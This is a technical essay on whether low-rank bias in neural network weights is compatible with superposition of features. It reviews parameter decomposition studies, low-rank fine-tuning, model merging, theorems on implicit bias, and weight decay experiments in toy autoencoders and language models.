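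The narrower reading is more useful for interpretability, which usually aims to find features that can occur together in many combinations. On this reading, the classifier results show that weight decay can make directions overlap while keeping the classes distinct, but they do not show that it produces codes from which a decoder can recover combinations. The chains that Pertl and colleagues used fit this reading better, since about one in five should have two or more labels. But the label directions come only from chains with a single label, so the measured overlaps do not show how well the collapsed networks represent several labels at once.

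## The view that each layer, task or mechanism is low rank but their sum is not

A weight matrix can have full rank even if each thing it does uses only a few directions. For example, if a layer stores the weights for many tasks and each task needs four directions, the weights for each task have low rank, but the layer as a whole may not. On this view, low-rank bias acts on the parts of a network, and superposition results from storing more parts than fit without overlap. A part might be the weights for one task, the weights for one mechanism (a single step of computation, such as attending to the previous word) or a whole layer.

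### How many low-rank parts fit in a layer

The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, because every output of A + B is an output of A plus an output of B. If T tasks each contribute a matrix of rank s to a layer with m inputs and m outputs, the rank of their sum is at most Ts or m, whichever is smaller. It can be much lower if the tasks share directions. For example, if 25 tasks all write to the same four output directions, the sum has rank at most 4.

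With m = 100 and s = 4, 25 tasks can each have their own four input and four output directions. The whole matrix then has rank 100. If the tasks are equally strong, all its singular values can be equal, so its stable rank is also 100. These singular values would not show that each task uses only 4 percent of the directions. A 26th task would have to share directions with the others.

Sharing causes interference because every task's weights act on every input. Suppose each task's weights copy the part of the input in its four input directions to its four output directions. If the tasks' Ts input directions cover all m dimensions equally, the squared lengths of the copied parts add up to Ts/m times the squared length of the input. When an input belongs to one task, that task copies all of it, so the other tasks' parts add up to Ts/m − 1 times its squared length. If the output directions are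 random, a fraction s/m of this unwanted output lands in the output directions of the task in use.

| Tasks T | Sum of the ranks | Highest rank of the whole matrix | Unwanted output, relative to the wanted output | Share that lands in the task's own output directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 650 | 2,600 | 100 | 25 | 1 |

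The last two columns give squared lengths. With four times as many tasks as fit separately, the interference that reaches a task's own outputs is only 12 percent of the signal. The interference equals the signal at 650 tasks, which is close to (m/s)². This calculation leaves out nonlinear steps, which could remove some of the interference.

Low-rank parts can add up to a full-rank matrix, but this arithmetic doesn't show that trained matrices are built this way. Any m × m matrix can be written as a sum of m rank-one matrices, usually in many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of the projections onto any two perpendicular directions. The claim that the parts are low rank is therefore informative only if some independent rule determines the parts.

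### Rank-one parts in toy models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, choose parts by how few of them the network needs on any one input. Their method works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, u_c v_cᵀ. A part reads the input along v_c and writes along u_c. There may be more parts than the rank of the matrix.
2. For each input, let a small trained function predict how important each part is, as a number g_c between 0 and 1.
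3. Multiply each part by a random number between g_c and 1, and run the network with the resulting weights. A part with importance 1 stays whole, while a part with importance 0 can end up at any strength.
4. Adjust the parts and the predictions so that the output stays the same, the parts add up to the original weights, and the importances are as small as possible.

The random strengths make the test strict. If two parts cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important.

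The simplest test is the toy autoencoder with five features in two dimensions. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, so its rank is 2. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 parts. Five ended up with substantial weight, each holding one column of W and zeros elsewhere. When only the first feature is active, the product Wf involves only the first column, so the network can do without the other four parts.

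If the five columns of W form a regular pentagon of unit vectors, both singular values of W are about 1.58, and W has the highest stable rank possible in two dimensions. Splitting W along its singular directions gives two parts, and most features need both. The five columns therefore describe how the network uses W better than those two parts do, even though W has only rank two. The method also recovered the columns of a model with 40 features in 10 dimensions almost exactly.

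One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* writes that superposition allows more features than dimensions, but not more circuits than weights. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 weights, so up to 10,000 rank-one parts can be independent as matrices, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Their sum still has rank at most 100. The rank of a matrix therefore puts almost no limit on the number of mechanisms it contains.

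Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, for which it is disputed whether the computation happens in superposition. The matrix leading into the neurons split into 100 parts, one for each feature. The matrix leading out of them split into 50 parts, but the network used many of these at once even when only one feature was active. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this second matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50, the highest rank it can have.

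That conclusion depends partly on the settings. An earlier method had split the same output matrix into about 100 parts, one per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute that split to a badly chosen limit on how many parts could be active. Their own method also produced roughly one part per feature when they penalized importance too strongly, but those parts reproduced the network's output less accurately. The more accurate decomposition contradicts the view that every mechanism is low rank.

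### Rank-one parts in language models

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and a width of 768. Besides random strengths, they used strengths that an optimizer chose to disturb the output as much as possible. They allowed 38,912 parts across 24 matrices. Of these, 9,972 stayed in use, with an average importance above one in a million, and the model needed about 205 at each token.

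The number of parts in use did not depend on how many the researchers allowed, unlike the number of directions in a sparse autoencoder. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number allowed varied eightfold. These figures come from a slightly different count, which included only parts active at least once in a million tokens. Neither count would include mechanisms rarer than that.

These results support the claim that each input needs only a small share of the weights. They give less support to the claim that the whole is high rank. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, or 18,432 in total, but little more than half that many parts are in use. In the second layer, 15 parts are in use in the attention query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and values and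 outputs determine what information it moves. If the 15 parts are all that matters in the query matrix, then the useful part of that matrix is low rank as a whole, because the queries of all six attention heads together depend on at most 15 of the 768 input directions.

However, the parts do not capture everything the model does. The original model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 2.71. It rose to 2.94 when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with nonzero importance at each token. The original model had reached that error after about 12 percent of its training compute, so much of what it learned afterward depends on weights that the decomposition treats as unimportant.

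Interference may explain some of this dependence. An inactive part still responds weakly to the current input if its reading direction overlaps the activation vector. These responses largely cancel across many inactive parts, but an optimizer can keep the ones that push the output one way and remove the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by measuring the KL divergence, or how far the model's predicted probabilities move. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization and 25 after 160. They argue that a valid decomposition of a network in superposition should not have to survive every such attack, but they do not know how much robustness to require.

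They also explain why rank is a poor measure of how simple a mechanism is. If two circuits write to the same direction u, their sum is u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one. In one theoretical construction, 64 rank-one circuits fit in layers of width 21, and groups of eight can merge into a single rank-one matrix in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in trained networks, where some parts seemed to serve two unrelated computations. They added a penalty to the method that favors splitting parts needed for many inputs.

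For larger models, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B into between 24,576 and 36,864 rank-one parts, with 32 active at a time on average. They tied each part to a feature of the activations, so that the part is active exactly when the feature is. To test whether the parts have clear meanings, they showed a language model four examples that activate one part and one that activates another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 57 to 68 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. For parts found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it was right 37 percent of the time on GPT-2 small but only 20 and 22 percent on the larger models.

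The comparison is not entirely even, because Cao and colleagues ran the older method on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole network. Still, it means that the evidence for splitting weights into parts that add up to the original comes mostly from small models. The new method requires only that the active parts reproduce the matrix's output on real inputs, not that all the parts add up to the weights. Its success shows that a few rank-one maps can approximate what a large matrix does on each input, which is a weaker claim than saying the matrix is a sum of such maps.

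### Low-rank updates from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a new task, is the most familiar case of a low-rank part of a larger sum. In low-rank adaptation, the update to a weight matrix W is a product BA, where B has s columns and A has s rows, so the update has rank at most s. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and s = 16, the update has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. Balzano and colleagues point out that W usually has full rank, so W + BA generally does too.

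Bushnaq and colleagues changed one behavior of their language model with a rank-one edit to its weights. They found a part of the model that was active on the first character of text emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its writing direction with one that raises the probability of the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edited model completed emoticons this way much more often. Updates trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this behavior because only a few parts seemed to be involved in it.

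The rank a weight update needs depends on how varied its changes to the layer's output must be. Suppose an update ΔW has to change the output by dᵢ on each input xᵢ. If the inputs are the columns of X and the changes are the columns of D, then ΔW·X = D, so the rank of ΔW must be at least the rank of D. If every input needs the same change, D has rank one even for a million inputs. If 1,000 inputs need unrelated changes, ΔW must have rank at least 1,000, provided the layer is wide enough. A deep network can divide the changes among its layers, but the available rank still limits how many unrelated changes it can make.

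Low-rank adaptation therefore provides little evidence about pretraining. The researcher, not training, sets the rank of the update. When the update works, it is probably because the pretrained model already has most of the features the task needs, and the update only has to redirect them. Pretraining had to build those features from random weights, which may have required far more directions.

### Merging models

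If the weights for different tasks occupy separate directions, adding the weights of separately trained networks should produce one network that can do all their tasks. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, prove that this works for two networks trained with weight decay if every training input of one task is nearly perpendicular to every training input of the other.

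The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with a single output, whose prediction is the inner product of a weight vector θ and the input. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ and then adds a multiple of each training input. After t steps,

θ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ,

where θ₀ is the starting vector and the αᵢ are numbers that depend on the training run. Now apply this model to an input x from the other task. The first term contributes (1 − ηλ)ᵗ⟨θ₀, x⟩, which weight decay shrinks toward zero. The second contributes Σᵢαᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩, which is small because the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Adding this model to the one trained on the other task therefore hardly changes the second model's predictions.

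Without weight decay, the contribution of the random initialization would never disappear. Interference from the other task is harder to control. If no inner product between the tasks exceeds ε in absolute value, the logistic loss used in the proof limits this interference to at most ε/λ. When λ and ε are both 0.01, this bound is 1, though the actual interference can be much smaller.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori extend the result to two-layer ReLU networks and deep linear networks. For deep ReLU networks, they prove it only in the limit of infinite training and for exactly perpendicular inputs. They attribute successful merging to low-rank bias, which they say leads the two networks to use non-overlapping subspaces. In the linear case, however, the weights for the two tasks separate because the training inputs do, regardless of how many directions each task uses.

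The more directions each task uses, the fewer tasks can be kept perpendicular. With a width of 100, 25 tasks can be perpendicular if the inputs for each span four dimensions, but not even two can if they span 60. If the inputs are only nearly perpendicular, each added network interferes somewhat with every other task. As with features, these contributions add up much faster when they all have the same sign than when their signs are random. If each one is 0.04, they reach the size of a signal of 1 after 25 added networks when the signs are the same and after 625 when they are random.

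The merged weights for a task are always present, so they can interfere even when the input has nothing to do with that task, whereas features interfere only when they are active together. This interference does not decrease when a task is rarely used, and the network needs nonlinear steps or better-separated inputs to suppress it.

### Rank in different layers

Layers can also be the low-rank parts. In a deep linear network without skip connections, the layer with the lowest rank limits the rank of the whole map. Most current language models have skip connections, so when a linear layer computes Wh from its input h, the next layer receives h + Wh. Even if W has rank 4, I + W leaves at least m − 4 directions unchanged, so information can bypass the low-rank layer. Together, 25 layers that each write to four new directions can fill a width of 100. In a ReLU network, the ReLU can also raise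 the rank again, as in the classifiers that pass ten classes through five dimensions.

Some low-rank theorems allow this because they bound an average over layers. For networks with a single output and weight decay, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove a lower bound on the average of ‖W‖₂/‖W‖ over the layers, where ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value and ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. The stable rank, as defined here, is 1 divided by the square of this ratio. Suppose three layers have a ratio of 1, so each has rank one, and a fourth has a ratio of 0.05, so its stable rank is 400. The average ratio is still 0.76, even though one layer uses hundreds of directions.

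They also describe an earlier theorem by Timor and colleagues (2023) that makes such a division of labor plausible. If a small network can fit the data, then a much deeper network that fits the data with the smallest possible weights has layers with low stable rank on average. A few layers can compute what the small network computes, while the additional layers pass on a representation that is already low-dimensional.

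Measurements show no simple trend with depth. Balzano and colleagues cite work suggesting that deeper layers tend to have more low-rank structure than shallow ones, and their own vision transformer example fits this. The number of parts that Bushnaq and colleagues counted in each layer of their language model follows a different pattern. The third column below compares the number of parts in use with the 4,608 directions available across each layer's six matrices.

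| Layer | Parts in use | Relative to available directions | Parts needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 80% | 45 |
| Second | 848 | 18% | 19 |
| Third | 1,943 | 42% | 50 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 75% | 92 |

The second layer has the fewest parts, and the last has almost as many as the first. The counts vary just as much within a layer. In the second layer, the value matrix has 15 times as many parts as the query matrix. These counts limit the rank of what the parts compute together, but they are not singular values, and the original matrices may contain many more directions. The counts come from a single small model, so it is unclear whether the pattern is typical.

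### Does the bias act on the parts?

Rank-one decompositions cannot show that mechanisms are low rank, because every part is rank one by construction. Which parts the network needs together is more informative. If a group of parts is always active together, the group is a single mechanism, and its rank can be as high as the number of parts in it. Bushnaq and colleagues identified the rank-50 mechanism in their toy model this way. In the language model, they found most single parts interpretable without grouping them, which suggests that many mechanisms there have low rank. But they did not tune their grouping method carefully, and a mechanism can have several parts that each look meaningful.

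This view also requires that low-rank bias be what makes the parts low rank. In a deep linear network, weight decay penalizes the singular values of the whole map, not those of each task separately. If 25 tasks of rank 4 use separate directions, the penalty in a very deep network applies to about 100 directions, compared with about 40 if the tasks can share 40. The penalty therefore favors a low rank for the sum, which on this view should be high. The sum would stay high rank only if the tasks together required that many directions.

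Each task may then be low rank because it is simple. For example, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove that in a deep linear network with a single output, weight decay reduces every weight matrix to rank one. Producing one number requires only one direction, and weight decay removes the rest. When networks train separately, as in their merging results, weight decay can remove directions that each network's own task does not need. When one network learns all the tasks together, weight decay removes only directions that no task needs enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping them.

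## The view that superposition lies outside the low-rank theorems

The low-rank theorems and the superposition studies may be about different kinds of networks. Most of the theorems describe a network that starts from tiny weights, fits a fixed set of examples exactly and often has a single output. Researchers usually find superposition in networks that train on a stream of sparse data and have thousands of outputs. If these networks do not meet the conditions of the theorems, the theorems do not rule out superposition in them.

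### Two sets of conditions

The table compares typical cases, and no theorem makes every assumption in the middle column. For example, the bound by Galanti and colleagues holds for any data and any starting weights, but it is usually too large to restrict the rank.

| Condition | Typical low-rank theorem | Typical superposition study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A finite set that the network fits exactly | A stream that the network never fits exactly |
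| Outputs | One, or many that a low-rank map can produce | One for every feature or token |
| Starting weights | Close to zero | Standard random scale |
| End of training | The limit of infinite time | A fixed number of steps |
| Optimizer | Plain gradient descent with tiny steps | Adam with decoupled weight decay |
| Readout | Often linear | Nonlinear |

Plain gradient descent learns stronger directions first because their gradients are larger. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels this advantage. Take the earlier two-layer network that learns singular values of 2 and 1 from a start of 0.01, so that each layer's weight for a direction starts at 0.1. If all the weights move at a speed of 1, the weaker direction reaches 90 percent of its target at time 0.85 and the stronger one at time 1.24, the reverse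 of their order under plain gradient descent. This example is idealized, since each weight in a real matrix contributes to many directions at once. Theorems about the smallest total norm also do not strictly apply to decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the error.

The number of dimensions the features need depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. Sparse optimization, which finds the fewest features that explain the activation vector, can succeed with a nearly linear width. For 100 active features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear map needs 10,000 dimensions and sparse optimization needs 100. A layer with a linear readout therefore can't lower its rank nearly as far without losing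 features.

Yunis also criticizes the theory for "impractical assumptions like near-zero initialization" and for often covering only deep linear or infinitely wide networks. But in the same work, Yunis found that effective rank fell in ordinary networks, including language models. A theorem's conclusion can hold even when its conditions are not met.

### A matrix whose norms grow while its rank falls

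Implicit bias does not always select the solution with the smallest norm, though many accounts describe it that way. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proved this even for linear networks, using the matrix completion problems mentioned earlier, in which every norm grows without limit.

Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix whose top right and bottom left entries are 1 and whose bottom right entry is 0. These three entries are visible, and the network has to fill in the top left entry, x. Every completion has determinant −1, so its rank is 2 and its singular values are σ and 1/σ, with σ ≥ 1.

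| x | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Nuclear norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.0001 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.00000001 |

The norm is small only when x is small, but the rank is close to 1 only when x is large. Razin and Cohen show that the same conflict arises for every norm and quasi-norm.

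They train a linear network with at least two layers by gradient flow from balanced weights. The determinant of the network's matrix can't change sign during training, because a singular value would have to pass through zero, and under the growth law it slows as it approaches zero and never reaches it. For common random starts, the determinant is positive half the time. The network then can't reach a completion, since every completion has a negative determinant, but it can get arbitrarily close to fitting the visible entries. As it does, the product of the two entries that should equal 1 approaches 1, and x times the bottom right entry must exceed that product to keep the determinant positive. When the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01, x must be above about 100. As the error goes to zero, x and every norm go to infinity, and the matrix gets ever closer to rank one.

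The theorem applies if the error goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that the error goes to zero for two-layer networks whose weight matrices initially multiply to a small multiple of the identity, and they observe it in experiments with other initializations and depths. If the visible 0 is slightly different, the growth stops at a finite value. For example, if that entry is 0.01 and the starting determinant is positive, a network that fits the data ends with x at 100 or above. The completion has rank one at exactly x = 100, but completions with x near zero have much smaller norms.

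This result refutes the claim that training minimizes a norm, but it is not evidence against low-rank bias, because the rank still falls toward its minimum. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, extends the rank account to some networks whose nonlinear steps are polynomials. The rank there is that of a tensor, an array with more than two indices, which describes the whole function.

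The example also shows that weight decay can work against low rank even when gradient descent's own bias favors it. For L layers, weight decay penalizes σ^(2/L) + σ^(−2/L), which is smallest when σ = 1 at any depth. With very weak decay, the best solution therefore has x close to 0 and two nearly equal singular values, which gives nearly the highest possible stable rank. Without decay, gradient flow can head toward rank one.

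### Two ReLU neurons that could share a direction

The low-rank bias can disappear when the network has a ReLU. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) studied a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, trained to map two input vectors of length 1 to two independent targets.

A first layer of rank one is enough. If the neurons' weight vectors point in opposite directions, the layer reduces each input to one number, h, and the neurons output ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Some choice of weights makes h positive for one training input and negative for the other, and the second layer then produces the targets. This is the earlier code for two features in one dimension, so the low-rank solution to this problem is also the one with superposition.

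Gradient flow does not find the rank-1 solution if the starting weights are small and the angle between the two training inputs is between 90 and 180 degrees. Once a neuron responds to only one input, only that input contributes to its gradient, so its weight vector moves only along that input. The two weight vectors therefore turn toward different inputs. They would have to be exactly opposite for the rank to be 1, and Timor and colleagues prove that they never are, so any solution with zero error that gradient flow reaches has rank 2.

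They also claim that training does not get close to low rank. In their experiment, 79 of 288 runs fitted the data, and all 79 had a stable rank near 2. But the inputs were only about 90.6 degrees apart. If the two weight vectors have equal lengths and point along inputs separated by an angle θ, the stable rank is 2/(1 + |cos θ|). This is 1.98 at the angle they used, 1.33 at 120 degrees and 1.01 at 170 degrees. Their theorem about approximate rank also weakens as the inputs approach opposite directions, because its constants depend on the angle.

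The experiment met most of the conditions in the middle column of the table. The dataset was finite, the starting weights had a length of 0.0001, and the optimizer was plain gradient descent with small steps. These conditions did not produce low rank or superposition in the nonlinear network, although a code with superposition would have fitted the data. However, the network had only two neurons, so it could have used at most one fewer direction.

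Timor and colleagues prove that deeper ReLU networks are biased toward low rank when they fit the data with the smallest total norm. This theorem underlies the division of labor between layers described earlier. Suppose a network with k layers, each with Frobenius norm at most B, fits the data. If a deeper network with L layers fits the data exactly with the smallest total norm, then the ratio of largest singular value to Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix, averages at least B^(−k/L) across its layers. For B = 10 and k = 3, this lower bound is 0.32 when L = 6 and 0.79 when L = 30.

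The proof relies on the network having a single output, because it extends the shallow network with layers of width one that pass this output on. A toy autoencoder would have to pass on enough numbers to reconstruct all its features, so the same extension would increase the norm of the weights much more. The theorem also assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest norm. Nobody has proved that gradient flow does this for squared error without weight decay.

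### Small datasets and stored data points

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) restored one of the missing conditions in the toy autoencoder itself. The original experiments used unlimited data, but they trained the same kind of model on finite datasets of various sizes, with 10,000 features and usually two dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so a typical example contained about ten active features, and they rescaled every example to length 1. They used Adam with decoupled weight decay and a standard starting scale.

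With few training examples, the feature directions formed no clear pattern, but the activation vectors for the examples formed a regular polygon. The model was storing data points in superposition. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the others. With an intermediate number of examples, the arrangement was irregular, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

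It is possible to work out how two dimensions can hold a hundred examples. Two examples share a feature only about 1 percent of the time, so suppose that none do. The model can then give all the features of one example the same direction, with lengths proportional to their values in that example. The whole example behaves like a single feature. If T examples lie evenly around a circle, their activation vectors need a squared length of

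1/(1 − cos(2π/T)),

with negative biases that cancel the overlap between neighbors. The formula gives 1.45 for five examples, as in the earlier pentagon, and 507 for a hundred. The reconstruction of every training example is exact.

Low rank requires much larger weights here. For a hundred examples, the circle needs a total squared norm of about 50,700 in W. In a layer with at least 50 dimensions, opposite pairs could store the same examples with a squared norm of 100. A penalty on the weights would therefore favor the 50-dimensional code over the two-dimensional one. Exact fitting alone does not favor the circle when more dimensions are available.

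Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main result in a comment that Henighan and colleagues published with the study. He found that models with two dimensions switch to storing features once each feature appears about ten times in the data, and that the strength of weight decay does not affect when they switch. If each feature appears with probability 0.001, ten appearances take about 10,000 examples. The original models switched at about 5,000 examples and his at about 20,000. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference.

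Finite data changed what the model stored but did not remove superposition. The experiment is a limited test of low-rank bias, because a width of two leaves almost no room for the rank to fall. But it is evidence against the simple view that low rank occurs only with finite data and superposition only with unlimited data.

### Neurons that mix features when there is enough room

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that regularization or noise in the neurons can also make a neuron respond to unrelated features, even when the layer has enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from chance at the start of training.

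Their main model resembles the toy autoencoder but adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty favors codes in which each feature uses only one neuron. Each feature starts with small random weights on all m neurons, and the neuron with the largest weight usually ends up representing it. Two features end up on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time, their weights have opposite signs, which lets the ReLU separate the features. With d features, there are about d²/2 pairs, so we should expect about d²/(4m) shared neurons.

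For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experiments roughly matched this estimate. Every feature could have had its own neuron, but two features can share one with opposite signs without increasing the loss if they never occur together, and every input in these experiments contained only one feature. If some inputs contained both features, separating them could lower the loss.

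These pairs meet the two-part definition of superposition, but they do not support the superposition hypothesis, because there are no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues likewise do not treat such mixing, by itself, as evidence of superposition when the width is ample.

The shared neurons also lower the rank. If 256 features occupy 256 neurons with 64 opposite pairs, only 192 neurons are in use, so the weight matrix has rank 192. The low rank and the overlapping directions then have the same cause, and it is neither a shortage of dimensions nor a bias toward using few of them. Someone who saw only the trained weights could easily conclude, wrongly, that low-rank bias had packed the features together.

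### Bounds that grow with the data

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies very wide two-layer ReLU networks with one output, trained by stochastic gradient descent with added noise and weight decay. It shows that the neurons' input weights and biases line up along a limited number of directions. The starting weights need not be small, and any positive weight decay is enough. The theorem also doesn't need the special data that earlier results of this kind often required, such as perpendicular inputs, labels that a single neuron could produce, or a training set of only three points.

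The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways to split the training inputs into two groups with a flat boundary, including the split that leaves one group empty. For three points on a line, P is 3, so there are at most five directions. P depends on the number of training inputs and the number of coordinates each one has. The table gives the bound for inputs in general position, meaning they have no special alignments.

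| Training inputs | One coordinate | Two coordinates | Ten coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 199 | 9,901 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 999,001 | about 5 × 10²³ |

The bound therefore grows with the data, and it grows quickly when the inputs have many coordinates. For an endless stream of new examples, it gives no limit. This supports the view that such theorems do not cover the conditions under which language models train.

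Having few directions is also different from having low rank, because the theorem allows a network to learn far more directions than there are dimensions. With two input coordinates, a neuron has two input weights and a bias, so its possible directions lie in a three-dimensional space. The bound for 100 examples allows 9,901 directions in that space.

A growing upper bound does not show that the number of learned directions grows. Liang and colleagues describe a result by Safran and colleagues (2022) for classification with one input coordinate. When a small network generated the labels, the number of directions the trained network used was at most proportional to the small network's width, however many examples there were. New data add directions only if the task needs them, as it might well when text keeps introducing rare words and facts, but would not when every example follows the same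 simple rule.

The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite width and vanishing noise, and its result about the weights assumes that they converge in a suitable sense. Liang and colleagues could not prove this convergence in general.

### Which condition should bring low rank back?

Any network with superposition will violate some condition of the theorems, so proponents of this view could explain away every apparent conflict by listing unmet conditions, without predicting anything. To make the view testable, they have to name a condition that would lower the rank if it were met.

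The clearest case comes from Elhage and colleagues, who removed the nonlinear readout, a ReLU, from their toy autoencoder. The model no longer showed superposition but still used all five of its dimensions, so its rank did not fall below its width.

Fitting a finite dataset exactly does not reliably lower the rank either. Yunis found that the middle layers of networks had a lower effective rank when trained on true labels than when trained on random ones. In a separate experiment, transformers were trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Without weight decay, training on 90 percent of the examples led to low-rank weights from the beginning, while training on 30 percent did not produce them within the training budget. More data went with lower rank, the opposite of what the growing bound might suggest. Learning a simple rule seems to matter more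 for low rank than having a small dataset.

Training for longer can raise or lower the rank. In greedy low-rank learning, stopping early keeps the rank low, whereas the classification theorems establish low rank only in the limit of infinite training. Proponents of the view therefore need to specify which theorem they mean before they can predict the effect of training to convergence.

Small starting weights are a better candidate. Frei and colleagues got a much lower stable rank when they trained an image classifier from smaller starting weights. Yunis varied the scale of another image classifier's starting weights by a factor of up to 1,000, and smaller weights made the singular directions of neighboring layers line up slightly more, as linear theory predicts. Neither experiment tested whether the networks held more features than dimensions.

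Even in the toy autoencoder, the theory gives little reason to expect small starting weights to keep the rank low. If all the features are equally common and important, the directions grow at nearly the same rate, so none gets far ahead early on. If some features are more common, small starting weights should only delay learning the others, as in linear networks. When there are many more features than dimensions, every dimension is useful, so the rank should stay low only temporarily.

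The number of outputs should have a more lasting effect. If an autoencoder had to return only the sum of its features, one dimension would be enough, and weight decay could remove the others. But the task would then no longer require the network to keep the features apart, so restoring this condition would remove the reason for superposition. A more informative test would keep all the outputs and add several linear layers between the features and the readout, since weight decay acts more like a penalty on the number of directions in deeper networks. If the penalty is strong enough, the theory would then predict that the network uses fewer directions than its width allows. None of the experiments above combines this test with a count of the features that a decoder can recover.

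Another problem for this view is that some ordinary networks show signs of low-rank bias even though they break the theorems' conditions. In Pythia language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Yunis found stronger alignment between the singular directions of neighboring layers in larger models. Yunis suggests that some of this may come from lower noise in larger matrices. But if alignment and falling effective rank still occur in language models, the failure of a theorem's assumptions cannot alone explain how those models hold their features.

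## Does weight decay pack features together or drop them?

If weight decay reduces the number of directions a layer uses, the features that depended on the lost directions can either be packed into the remaining ones, where they overlap with other features, or be dropped. Packing keeps the number of features the same and raises the number per dimension, while dropping lowers the number of features. The two are easy to confuse because most experiments measure only the rank of the weights or the lengths of the feature directions, neither of which shows how many features a decoder can recover.

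### From weight growth to weight decay

The most direct evidence that weight decay drops features comes from toy autoencoders in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. The paper trained them with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, with one feature active at a time on average. It used ten decay strengths, spaced evenly from −1 to 1. Positive values shrink the weights at each step, as in standard weight decay. Negative values move the length of each feature's direction toward 1.

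The study counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With negative weight decay, the models represented nearly all 1,000 features. With strong positive decay, they represented about m features, mostly the most frequent ones. The pattern was similar whether features were equally common or some were much rarer. Larger models with 10,240 features represented about m of them at a decay of 0.1 and all of them at a decay of −1.

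The result for negative decay follows partly from the decay term itself, which pushes every direction toward length 1. Almost every feature will then count as represented, even if no decoder can recover it. The positive settings are more informative, but the sweep uses ten evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, which skip zero and make the mildest positive value about 0.11. At the study's learning rates and training length, that value is enough to shrink a direction that no gradient maintains by a factor of tens of thousands. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about the range between no decay and fairly strong decay. Superposition can survive some weight decay, because the toy autoencoders of Henighan and colleagues formed pentagons while training with it.

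A short calculation shows why decay drops rare features first. Take an on/off feature that is active with probability p and has a dimension to itself, and let s be the squared length of its direction. The toy autoencoder multiplies by the direction twice, so it reads an active feature as s. With a penalty of λ‖W‖², this feature contributes

p(1 − s)² + λs

to the training objective. The minimum is at s = 1 − λ/(2p), or at zero if p is below λ/2. At λ = 0.001, the best model drops every feature that occurs in fewer than one input in 2,000, even if it has a dimension to spare.

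The study used decoupled weight decay with Adam, so this exact threshold does not apply to it, but its models failed in the same way. At a decay of about 0.5, they came closest to keeping exactly the m most frequent features. Stronger decay also removed features that would have fitted without interference. When some features were much rarer than others and the decay was close to 1, models could represent fewer than m features, and widening them did not always increase that number.

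Language models do not follow this pattern. Their output heads give every token a direction of substantial length, although their developers do not train them with negative decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as a common default. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* concludes that language models are in strong superposition but says it did not study why. The same decay value can also shrink weights by different amounts in the two settings, because the total shrinkage also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

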